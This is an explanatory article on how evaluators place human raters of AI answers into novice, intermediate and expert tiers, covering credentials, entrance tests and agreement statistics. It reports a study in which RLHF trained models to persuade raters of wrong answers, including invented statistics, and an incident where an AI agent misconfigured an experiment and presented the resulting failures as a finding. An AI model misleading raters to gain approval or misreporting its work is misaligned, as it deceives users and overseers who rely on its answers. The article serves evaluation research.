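# Sorting raters by expertise: how people who judge AI answers are placed in novice, intermediate and expert tiers

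## What rater tiers are and why evaluators want them

Companies and researchers who build AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge what the systems write. Raters score an answer, compare it with another or mark it right or wrong. They differ in how well they can tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, so evaluators sort them into novice, intermediate and expert tiers. A tier is a group of raters who are supposed to have the same level of expertise on a stated kind of task.

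A patient might ask a chatbot how to take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis and get a polite, well-organised reply that explains what the drug does, mentions blood tests, and says to take a tablet every day. A lay rater might see nothing wrong and approve the reply, but a pharmacist would reject it because arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week and daily doses have killed people.

Approval is a rater's favourable judgement of an answer, whether or not the answer is correct. An answer is correct if it passes a check that does not depend on the rater under study. That check is usually an answer key, the set of answers against which evaluators mark raters. For the methotrexate question, the key might come from the drug's official dosing instructions. Evaluators can also use a key to sort raters into tiers by setting a pass mark, the score at which a rater moves from one tier to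 the next.

The gap between approval and correctness matters more once ratings feed back into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Correctness affects this process only through the raters' judgments, so if raters cannot tell a persuasive wrong answer from a right one, both earn the same reward.

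Suppose an old model and a new one each answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right. Novices approve 65 of the old model's answers and 80 of the new model's, while experts approve 62 and 61. Average approval across all raters would rise, which a developer could easily mistake for progress. Separating the results by tier shows that something about the new model's answers misled the novices but not the experts. Misplacement, which means putting raters in a tier that does not match their true accuracy, blurs this contrast. If the experts' approval had also risen while correctness stayed flat, only the answer key could have exposed the problem.

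Evaluators also sort raters to save money. Judgements from experts with no time limit are more accurate, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that these judgements are too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. An evaluator who knows where novices go wrong can reserve experts' time for those cases.

### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

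Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF would make a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. They used two tasks that already had answer keys. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Three to five readers with no time limit had settled each correct answer, and Wen and colleagues reduced the options to that answer and the most tempting wrong one. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a correct program had to pass all of them.

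They fine-tuned two small models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs, and then applied RLHF. For the questions, they tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

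Thirty-five of the raters came from the freelance site Upwork and mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The other 10 were computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Raters judged answers to 250 sampled questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from a model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more when they were right.

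Approval went up by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model, 6.0 with the task-specific one and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely moved. The raters' own accuracy got worse:

| Setting in Wen and colleagues | Rater error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
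| Reading questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the task-specific setting, the raters ended up misjudging answers more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. One reading question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would end up with more money, and supported it with invented statistics about gains to the British and American economies. A rater wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

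*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the original study's code. On the reading task, the training setup cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model did not have enough text to determine the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. Neither model had much basis for telling right answers from wrong ones, so training favoured arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues restored the full text in the general-reward setting, moved to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason in writing first, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking (a rising reward alongside falling accuracy) disappeared. The reward hacking also disappeared when they kept the new model but shortened the stories again, although accuracy then stayed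 near chance, so the truncation cannot be the whole explanation.

The critics tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their critique mostly weakens the claim that a *standard* RLHF pipeline produces this much misleading behaviour. It weakens the measurements of the raters much less, because the raters saw two sets of answers of about equal correctness and approved more of the wrong ones in the second set, regardless of how the model came to write them.

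However, Wen and colleagues recruited people of broadly similar ability within each task and did not study how the result changes across rater tiers. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, but it is impossible to tell from these data whether the rest were more expert or just luckier.

Skilled judges are still needed even though models have become far stronger. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's benchmark index. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from the previous month's round that a skilled judge can catch. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output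 limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Someone who had never run such an experiment might well have approved this report.

### What a tier measures

"Expertise" in a rater covers at least three things: subject knowledge, care, and skill at judging other people's answers. A rater with subject knowledge knows, for example, that methotrexate is a weekly drug. A careful rater reads the whole reply, including the dosing line near the end, even when it is the eightieth reply of the day. A rater skilled at judging answers knows where errors are easy to miss, discounts a confident tone, and recognises a correct answer in unfamiliar words.

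A rater can easily have some of these qualities without the others. A pharmacist who skims will still miss the error in the daily dose, despite knowing the correct one. A conscientious layperson who checks every sentence against a leaflet will catch the error only if the leaflet gives the dosing schedule. And a pharmacist who is both knowledgeable and careful may keep rejecting sound replies because they leave out a caution she would have included.

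The programmers in the 2024 experiment seem to be a real example. They knew Python and made an effort. They spent slightly longer judging programs from the model after RLHF than before it (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had found that such raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. After RLHF, the model's wrong programs could pass every test that a rater wrote. These raters seem to have lacked skill at finding faults in programs they hadn't written, though a ten-minute limit probably made this harder.

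Expertise also depends on the kind of task, so the same person can fall into different tiers. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, specialists from other fields served as the non-experts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) instead varied the questions and largely kept the same people. They hired five experts, four with doctorates, to judge long AI-written reports on research questions. In the "near-expert" condition, four of them picked existing questions in or near their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately and judged the resulting reports.

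The experts' judgements differed between the two conditions. They agreed with an AI judge on whether passages were relevant to the question 43.3% of the time as near-experts and 54.7% as deep experts. On whether citations fully supported the claims, they agreed with it less often as deep experts (53.3%, compared with 63.3% as near-experts), which Hwang and colleagues attribute to deep experts expecting more of the evidence. When the experts reviewed their disagreements with the AI judge about relevance, they deferred to it more often as near-experts. The samples are small (60 and 75 comparisons), the questions necessarily differed between conditions, and agreeing with an AI judge doesn't make a rating correct. Still, a label such as "expert, computer science" would have put most of these people in the same tier both times and hidden the difference.

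A higher tier is not always better. Hwang and colleagues recommend near-experts for checking an AI judge that is meant to stand in for general users, because specialists' demands may differ from those of general users.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

Any method of sorting raters is a measurement, so it can be unreliable or invalid. It is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when repeated, for example with the same rater a week later or with a different set of questions, and valid to the extent that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A spelling test might be reliable, placing raters in the same order every time, but not valid for finding people who can spot a wrong drug dose.

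Evaluators often report agreement, which is how often raters give the same judgement as each other. It is evidence of reliability only. The raw percentage also flatters raters, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree often by accident. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater approves. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 answers. Both approve 60, both reject 15, Ana alone approves 15 and Ben alone approves 10. They agree on 75, so p_o = 0.75. Ana approves 75% of the answers and Ben 70%, so by chance they would both approve 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 and both reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, which makes p_e = 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means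 perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, 0.25 for Ana and Ben. D_e is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all the ratings and drew pairs at random. Their 200 ratings contain 145 approvals and 55 rejections, so D_e = (2 × 145 × 55) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.401 and alpha is about 0.376, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more practical because it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped items, and on a five-point scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

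When nearly every answer gets the same verdict, percentage agreement can be high while kappa is low. If two raters both approve the same 90 answers out of 100 and each rejects a different five, they agree 90% of the time, but kappa is about −0.05. The two measures therefore can't be compared directly, although published comparisons sometimes list them side by side. The survey of similar benchmarks by Hwang and colleagues gives 68.4% agreement for one benchmark and a kappa of 0.87 for another. Percentage agreement also depends on how ties are counted. Hwang and colleagues' own experts agreed on 55.0% of comparisons, or 82.9% with half credit for cases where only one of the two called a tie.

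More important for tiers, neither statistic uses the answer key. If 25 of the 60 answers that Ana and Ben both approved are fluent but wrong, kappa is still 0.375. Something similar happened in the 2024 experiment, where the programmers' judgements correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. If each rater's mistakes had been independent of the others', a correlation of 0.49 with correctness would imply a correlation of about 0.24 (0.49 squared) between raters. The much higher figure suggests that the programmers tended to misjudge the same programs. Raters can agree well because they share expertise or because they share a blind spot, so an evaluator who forms an "expert" tier from those who agree most may be selecting people with the same blind spot.

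### Four ways to place a rater

Evaluators disagree about what should qualify a rater for a tier. They can use credentials, meaning the degrees, licences, job titles or years in practice that a rater offers as evidence of expertise. They can set an entrance test before work begins and use the score to decide whether to admit a rater, or to which tier. They can mix known-answer items, questions whose correct answers they already have, into the ordinary work and check the rater's answers. They can also use a track record, meaning the rater's accuracy on past work, measured directly or through a proxy. Evaluators can combine these methods, as Wen and colleagues did when they recruited people by background and then checked their error rates.

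## The case for credentials

Credentials are the easiest of the four methods to use. A company that wants someone to check chatbot replies about methotrexate can look up a pharmacist's licence in a few minutes. An entrance test or a set of known-answer items takes work to prepare, and a track record builds up only as the rater judges replies.

Evaluators who rely on credentials also see a licence as evidence of far more testing than they could do themselves. A pharmacist has taken years of exams that other people wrote and marked, and has worked under supervision before qualifying. An entrance test for raters might have 20 questions, none of them about methotrexate. Judging the pharmacist by that test alone ignores most of the evidence about what they know.

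Credentials can also make raters accountable, because they attach the ratings to a person with a professional reputation. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used ten physicians as raters for a benchmark, and all ten are named as co-authors. The argument is weaker for anonymous work, since a regulator is unlikely to discipline a pharmacist for approving a bad chatbot reply on a freelance site. It also assumes that the person doing the rating is the one who holds the licence.

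The best reason to use credentials is probably that they can be used without an answer key. Entrance tests and known-answer items need a key, and so does a track record, unless the evaluator uses a proxy such as agreement with other raters. For example, a patient with poor kidney function and a history of severe flares might ask whether to stop methotrexate before a hip operation. Official guidance may not settle that case, and a rheumatologist's opinion could be the best check available. Even where a key exists, somebody had to write it, and evaluators usually choose that person by credential, so someone who uses a test instead of credentials may still be relying on them indirectly.

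These reasons explain why so many evaluators start with credentials, but they don't show that people with credentials judge more accurately, which is a disputed empirical question.

### GPQA: the same training in a different field

GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that Rein and colleagues built in 2023, is one of the best-known evaluations to divide people by credential. The experts held a PhD in the question's field or were working towards one. The "non-experts" were equally well trained, but in a different field. ai-radar, an online glossary, describes them as people with PhDs in adjacent fields. So a chemist would be an expert on a reaction mechanism and a non-expert on quantum computing.

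An expert wrote each question, along with the correct answer and three wrong ones. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer could then revise it once. A third expert in the field answered the revised version. Finally, three non-experts tried to answer it with unrestricted access to the web.

The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time across all the questions that Rein and colleagues collected. The other 35% could reflect faulty questions or the experts' own mistakes, so Rein and colleagues read the experts' comments. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert had admitted a mistake or described how it happened. Counting these cases as agreement adds about nine percentage points, which gives the often-quoted figure of 74%.

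The non-experts got 34%, according to labindex, a directory of AI benchmarks. Guessing among four options would give 25%. To see how large the gap is, suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random. If they know a share *k* of the answers, their accuracy *a* is:

a = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

On this model, the experts knew 53% of the answers (65% excluding mistakes they acknowledged), and the non-experts knew 12%. The model is crude, since people can often rule out one or two options, but it shows how little the non-experts' training and web access helped them.

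Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. In a rough breakdown of the time per question, each expert check took 15 minutes and each non-expert check took 20. In practice, the non-experts averaged over 35 minutes per question, about twice as long as the experts, partly out of interest and partly because Rein and colleagues offered large bonuses for correct answers.

Rein and colleagues paid experts almost $100 an hour on average, or about $200 for the two hours that went into each question. The whole set cost around $120,000, not including Rein's salary. Experts were also hard to recruit, because most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income.

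GPQA's two groups had the same level of education but differed in whether their field matched the question. A recruiter who required only "a PhD in science, finished or in progress" for the expert tier would have accepted both groups, even though one scored 65% and the other 34%.

The size of the gap may not carry over to rating ordinary AI answers. GPQA's questions were meant to be "Google-proof", or hard for people outside the field to answer even with a search engine, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. The participants also answered the questions themselves, whereas a rater judges an answer that someone else has written. A non-expert who couldn't have produced the right answer might still notice a contradiction in a bad one, or might believe it.

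Models have since outscored the experts. The experts scored 81.3% on the Diamond subset, which contains 198 of the more reliable questions. That score is inflated, because Rein and colleagues selected these questions partly on whether the experts had answered them correctly. By June 2026, labindex listed scores of 93–94% for the top models. A doctorate in the right field therefore no longer guarantees that a rater knows more than the model, at least on exam-style questions. A defender of credentials could reply that checking a worked answer is often easier than producing one, but GPQA did not test that.

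### Where current evaluations set the bar

OpenAI required unusually demanding credentials for *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on realistic work tasks. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and had 14 on average. They also needed a résumé that showed professional recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. After using these credentials to narrow the field, OpenAI required the remaining candidates to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

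Other evaluators have set quite different standards for expertise. Specialists judged answers to questions from their own fields for *ExpertQA* (2023) and wrote professional tasks and their scoring criteria for *ProfBench* (2025). Specialists checked and scored research code for *LMR-BENCH* (2025), worked on tasks from several professions for *Xpertbench* (2026), and graded documents for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026).

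| Evaluation | Credential required | People recruited |
|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Four years in the occupation, plus a strong résumé | Average of 14 years' experience |
| *ExpertQA* | Formal education in the field and three years' work in it | 484 people from 26 countries, at $15 an hour |
| *ProfBench* | PhD, MBA or equivalent work experience | 38 people, 44.7% with a PhD; on average 5.24 years since their highest degree |
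| *LMR-BENCH* | Two of three: a PhD or several peer-reviewed papers; two recent first-author papers at top venues; service as a reviewer or similar standing | 30 specialists, including several faculty members |
| *Xpertbench* | Three years' practical experience | About 61% affiliated with leading Chinese universities and research institutions |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | A bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents | 46 contractors, at $35 an hour |

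A new chemistry graduate could grade documents under the last of these rules, but would need three more years to qualify for *ExpertQA* and would have little chance of meeting the standard for *LMR-BENCH*. An "expert" in one paper may therefore be someone another team would have rejected. The lower requirements may be reasonable, since a bachelor's degree might be enough for grading an introductory text. But an evaluator can't compare "expert" error rates across studies without checking who the experts were.

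Like OpenAI, some of these evaluators also judged experts by their work. The *Xpertbench* team removed experts whose work was poor or inconsistent. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a separate team could exclude graders who failed attention checks or agreed too little with the others. It excluded one, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changes the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%.

Two recent studies each used qualifications to separate tiers of raters. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had people mark errors in English–Russian translations. Their expert tier consisted of 35 professional translators, all native Russian speakers with advanced English and substantial industry experience. Popov and colleagues preferred a degree in linguistics or translation but didn't require one. Experts also had to pass an interview and a test in which they corrected a translation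 and checked facts in the source. The second tier consisted of 82 "assessors", native Russian speakers who had shown advanced English on a standardised test but needed no degree or professional experience. Both tiers received the same training materials on how to mark errors.

The median expert took 14 minutes per passage and the median assessor took 5. Experts also earned about twice as much per hour, so an expert's annotation cost five to six times as much as an assessor's. But experts missed fewer errors. When Popov and colleagues compared two experts' annotations, one expert had found 46.8% of the errors the other had marked. Assessors working in the same side-by-side layout found 39.3%. The errors assessors marked were about as likely to match an expert's as those marked by a fellow expert (47.1% against 44.3%).

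This offers some support for the expert tier, but the answer key consisted of experts' annotations, so the figures measure how closely each group's annotations matched those of experts. They also don't isolate the effect of professional experience, because the experts had passed a further test and spent nearly three times as long on each passage.

For some tasks, the relevant credential is being a native speaker rather than having a particular degree or job. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) studied whether AI replies in 47 language varieties sounded like a native speaker's. Whitehouse and colleagues treated Mexican and European Spanish as separate varieties and looked for native speakers from the right region. An outside vendor supplied one group of raters, verified their identity and location, and required them to pass a fluency certification. Whitehouse and colleagues also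 hired one expert in each of 43 languages, after prescreening and a 30-minute language interview with a specialist.

Both groups then took practice tests with a pass mark of 80%, so the test score did not separate the tiers. The tiers differed in the interview and in what happened afterwards. Experts had two or three live question sessions a week, while the vendor's raters had one. Whitehouse and colleagues also used the experts' ratings as the reference for checking the vendor's raters. An interviewer who chose the wrong expert for Marathi, for example, would therefore have corrupted the standard for everyone else rating Marathi, as well as that expert's own ratings.

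Readers need to know about choices like these to interpret a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI, asks developers who include a human comparison group to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also calls for disclosure when, for example, all the experts come from one research group. For GPQA, though, both groups' degrees would have looked much the same, so a reader would also have needed to know how each person's field related to the questions they answered.

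### How close the match must be

If raters need expertise in the field they judge, evaluators have to decide how closely the two must match. Biology includes both ecology and structural biology, and an expert in one is not obviously qualified to judge experiments in the other. *SciPredict* (2026) compares how well models and people predict the results of experiments. Although 74.4% of the people had doctorates, the organisers still mapped each person's expertise to particular subdomains, so that poor predictions would not simply reflect a mismatch between the person's expertise and the experiment.

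A more precise approach is to score how well raters' expertise matches the material they judge. *ReviewScore* (2025) reports such scores for annotators who judged whether peer reviews of AI papers were misinformed. Each annotator has a score out of five for how relevant the assigned papers were to them. The average was 4.06, and no score fell below 3 (moderate relevance). The scores also show that some groups of annotators were better matched to their papers than others, which a list of degrees would not show.

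Evaluators can also pay people to study beforehand so that their knowledge better matches the task. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at designing and interpreting experiments. Its 24 experts already had research experience directly related to their tasks, and some had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The organisers still paid each expert for 4–16 hours of reading about the relevant field and required a short literature review before the work began. They apparently did not assume that even a closely related background would be fresh or specific enough.

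Hwang and colleagues come closest to directly testing how much a finer match changes ratings. They compared near-experts, who judged reports on existing questions, with deep experts, who wrote their own questions. The near-experts first labelled the existing questions as within, near or outside their expertise. Each then received five from the first two groups, starting with those labelled "within". Some of these questions may therefore have been squarely in the rater's field, which makes "near-expert" a slight understatement.

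Near-experts and deep experts differed most clearly when they reconsidered their disagreements with the AI judge. Hwang and colleagues took the ten questions with the most disagreement from each condition, yielding 151 disputes over whether a passage was relevant. Raters saw the judge's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their own verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. In both conditions they kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time. Near-experts more often switched to the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective (p = 0.004).

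Near-experts may have been less confident in their own judgment, so a reasonable-sounding explanation was enough to change their minds, while deep experts may have recognised points on which specialists disagree. If so, an evaluator who shows raters an AI judge's reasoning should expect it to sway raters more when their expertise matches the subject less closely.

However, the 151 disputes came from at most five people, and the statistical test treats them as independent. One or two raters who gave way easily could account for much of the difference. The deep experts were also defending verdicts on questions they had written, and people may be less willing to give way on their own questions, whatever their expertise.

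Another weakness of the wider comparison between the two conditions is that Hwang and colleagues could not get access to one of the AI systems, Elicit, for the deep-expert condition and had to replace it. Raters and the AI judge had regularly disagreed about Elicit's reports, so removing them might explain why agreement about relevance rose. But it can hardly explain why agreement on the overall score, averaged over all the criteria, fell from 66.7% to 58.7%, since removing Elicit should have raised that figure too. The closer match, or writing their own questions, probably did change how these raters judged. Whether it made them more accurate is unknown, because there was no independent key.

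### Letting raters abstain

An evaluator can also leave part of the matching to the raters by letting them decline a question. Philipp and colleagues had physicians label each AI-written answer "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", the last for when they lacked the specific medical expertise to judge with confidence. The option was useful because the questions came from flashcards for the German state medical examination, while eight of the ten physicians work in neurology departments. All ten had the right credential for "medicine", but a neurologist may not have thought about obstetrics for years.

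The physicians abstained more on harder questions, with the median rate rising from 2.68% for the easiest group to 13.74% for the hardest. Individuals differed widely. In the hardest group the upper quartile was 41.33%, so some physicians declined to judge around two in five of these answers. The two AI judges that agreed best with the physicians never abstained.

This pattern is consistent with physicians recognising the limits of their competence, but it isn't strong evidence that they did. The same physicians rated the difficulty of the questions, and someone who lacks the expertise for a question will tend to call it hard. Philipp and colleagues also did not test whether the physicians would have misjudged the answers they declined to rate. A rater who doesn't know that methotrexate is taken weekly may confidently approve a daily dose instead of abstaining.

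Abstaining also changes which answers get rated. In a follow-up study of citations, Hwang and colleagues allowed 15 AI researchers to skip claims beyond their expertise, but told them to avoid doing so where possible, because skipping could tilt the sample towards simpler claims. Abstaining can also distort tier placement. Suppose a rater judges 80 easy answers with 90% accuracy and 20 hard ones with 60% accuracy, for 84% overall. If she abstains on all the hard ones, her measured accuracy rises to 90%, although she knows no more than before. With a pass mark of 85%, she would move up a tier. An evaluator who allows abstentions therefore needs to check how often each rater abstains, as well as how accurate the remaining judgements are.

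## The case for entrance tests

An entrance test can give applicants a sample of the work they would do. An evaluator who needs people to check chatbot replies about methotrexate can show each applicant 20 replies, some with planted errors, and count how many the applicant judges correctly. The score depends on care and skill at judging as well as subject knowledge, whereas a pharmacist's licence is mainly evidence of subject knowledge.

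In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) had to pass an English test before evaluating summaries. Like the job, the test involved verifying facts and matching summaries against key facts. Other tests resemble the work less. Whitehouse and colleagues recruited raters to judge replies in 47 language varieties, but the raters' practice tests used English examples. Such a test could show that a Marathi speaker understood the criteria for tone and fluency, but not that she could apply them to Marathi.

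Tests also give people without the usual degree a chance. A self-taught programmer might be excellent at finding bugs, and a nurse who has looked after arthritis patients for years might catch the methotrexate error as reliably as a pharmacist. *QuALITY* (2021), by Pang, Parrish and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. To build the set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues later used, they paid 37 freelancers $30 each to write ten questions about a new passage, then hired the 22 who did best. Seven of the 22 had no degree in English, literature, philosophy, creative writing or education. However, they had picked the 37 from 169 applicants after inviting people with relevant degrees or experience, so some good candidates without credentials may never have reached the test. The freelancers also wrote questions, which is a different job from rating answers.

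A test also produces a score, which an evaluator can divide into as many tiers as they need, whereas a licence only separates people who have it from people who don't. One annotation pipeline sorted workers into gold, silver and bronze grades, which requires a score of some kind. If everyone takes the same test, "intermediate" can mean the same thing in different countries, unlike a bachelor's degree.

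### How OpenAI and Meta tested their raters

Two of the most detailed published accounts of screening for RLHF come from OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023. OpenAI was training InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that followed instructions better. It found contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Some users' requests involved toxic, sexual or political material, so OpenAI wanted raters who would notice sensitive content and handle it well. It used four criteria:

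1. *Flagging sensitive content.* Candidates marked which requests and answers could provoke strong negative feelings, and researchers compared the results with their own labels.
2. *Ranking answers.* Candidates ranked several model answers to the same request by overall quality, and researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. *Writing answers.* Candidates replied to a small set of sensitive requests that needed a nuanced response. Researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades.
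4. *Self-assessment.* Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team that could cover many areas.

OpenAI set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The cutoffs were soft because the researchers made the final choice of raters subjectively, using anonymised results.

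Meta's screening for Llama 2, a family of models that it released for others to download, was longer and had firmer pass marks. It consisted of four tests:

1. *Language skills.* A timed test of about 50 minutes covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, and an average score of 4 on the other two.
2. *Sensitive topics and ranking.* Candidates answered 42 questions, including two that required written answers. They had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
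3. *Quality standards.* Candidates graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that members of Meta's team had already completed. They passed if they matched the team's preferences on more than 26, which works out at 87% or higher.
4. *Writing answers.* Candidates chose at least 6 of 18 prompts and wrote responses. Meta's staff graded each one, and candidates needed an average above 4.

Both companies mainly tested whether candidates agreed with their own staff. OpenAI's researchers supplied the labels and rankings and graded the writing. Meta tested grammar and reading comprehension, but its other three tests depended on staff preferences or grades. This is reasonable for judging whether a joke is too offensive for a company's product, because that is partly a matter of company policy, which the staff know. It makes less sense for questions of fact. If the staff had ranked a polished reply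 that wrongly recommended daily methotrexate above a clumsy correct one, a candidate who spotted the error would have lost a mark.

OpenAI also changed its own standard. It told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A candidate whose rankings matched the researchers' under one instruction might not have matched them under the other.

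OpenAI's screening may not have made raters more consistent either. To find out whether InstructGPT also pleased people who hadn't helped to train it, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without testing them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the group that had passed the screening. The screening may still have worked, since raters can agree and be wrong, and OpenAI was mostly looking for people alert to sensitive content. But the result is a reason for caution in citing InstructGPT as proof that entrance tests work.

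*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that in 2022 Anthropic selected raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality, although it banned a few whose work was very poor. It mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* links this difference to what a company wants from its raters. A company that wants them to extend its staff's judgement to far more answers than the staff could rate can sensibly test for agreement with staff. But if it wants independent evidence about which answers are good, requiring that agreement would tend to screen out the people most likely to correct the staff's mistakes.

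The leading laboratories seem to have disclosed less about their entrance tests since 2023. It is hard to find a later RLHF screening for which any of them published the questions and pass marks, as Meta did. OpenAI mentions a quiz for the professionals who worked on *GDPval*, but that was for an evaluation, not for RLHF. Smaller projects describe their tests, though often briefly. For *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, candidates could begin live work only if their agreement with expert labels met "project thresholds".

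A survey of published papers may not show how common entrance tests are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), which examines how language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025 report on their annotators, uses a single yes-or-no field for the screening of crowdworkers. A paper gets a "yes" whether its workers took a test or only needed a track record, such as a 95% acceptance rate on previous jobs.

### Tests of skill and knowledge

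Staff preferences affect an entrance test less when its questions have answers that people can check. Pang and colleagues used such a test to choose the readers who decided the correct answers for QuALITY. Wen and colleagues used those answers as their answer key, so the error rates in their 2024 experiment partly depend on how well the entrance test worked.

The test was open to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, who had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an acceptance rate of at least 98%. They read a passage of about 3,000 words, answered ten multiple-choice questions, and judged the quality of each question. Two of the questions were deliberately ambiguous. To pass, a worker had to get at most one of the clear questions wrong and recognise at least one of the ambiguous questions as faulty and at least half of the clear ones as clear.

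The last two rules make this a better test for raters than an ordinary reading exam. A rater who always picks the most plausible option could do well on the clear questions but would miss the faulty ones, and a rater who complains about every question would also fail. Such a test is hard to write. Pang and colleagues later found that one of their supposedly clear questions was also ambiguous, and stopped counting it.

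Pang and colleagues paid workers $5 to take the test and another $5 if they passed. Of the 148 who took it, 45 (30%) passed, so these payments came to $965, or about $21 for each worker who passed. That is cheap next to the $100 an hour that GPQA's experts earned, although it leaves out the platform's fees and the researchers' time.

The workers who passed went on to agree with the final answers 91.2% of the time. This is a good result, but their own votes had helped decide those answers. Pang and colleagues also later removed 11 workers, about a quarter of those who passed, because their accuracy fell below 75% in a round. Nobody knows how many of the 103 who failed would have done well, because none of them went on to the real work. Most evaluators can't tell how many good raters they turned away, for the same reason.

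Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, gave three groups of raters ten-question tests, with a pass mark of 8, before they checked a benchmark for AI tutors. The undergraduates had to separate five sound science questions from five with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. The doctoral students saw exchanges between a student and a tutor, each labelled with the kind of harm to learning it supposedly showed, and had to confirm or reject the label. Workers from the online platform Prolific took a version of this test with broader labels.

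Six of seven undergraduates passed the entrance test, as did all three doctoral students and 24 of 33 Prolific workers (73%). Hazra and colleagues say the doctoral students' success is consistent with their expertise, but three people are too few to show much. If doctoral students had the same 73% chance of passing as the Prolific workers, all three would pass 38% of the time. The Prolific workers were hardly novices, since they needed a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to take the test. The pass mark for this group is also uncertain, because Hazra and colleagues give it as "at least 80%" in one place and "more than 8 out of 10" in another. A worker with exactly eight right answers would pass only under the first rule.

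Evaluators can also test raters on each topic separately. In *A Good Talk Doesn't Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!*, Mondal, Garimella and colleagues (2026) studied how well videos explain research papers. They used 20 papers with seven videos each, and asked viewers questions about a paper after they had watched one of its videos. To judge the videos for a paper, a rater first had to correctly answer at least seven of ten questions about the background knowledge the paper assumed. The same person could therefore qualify for one paper but not for another in the same field.

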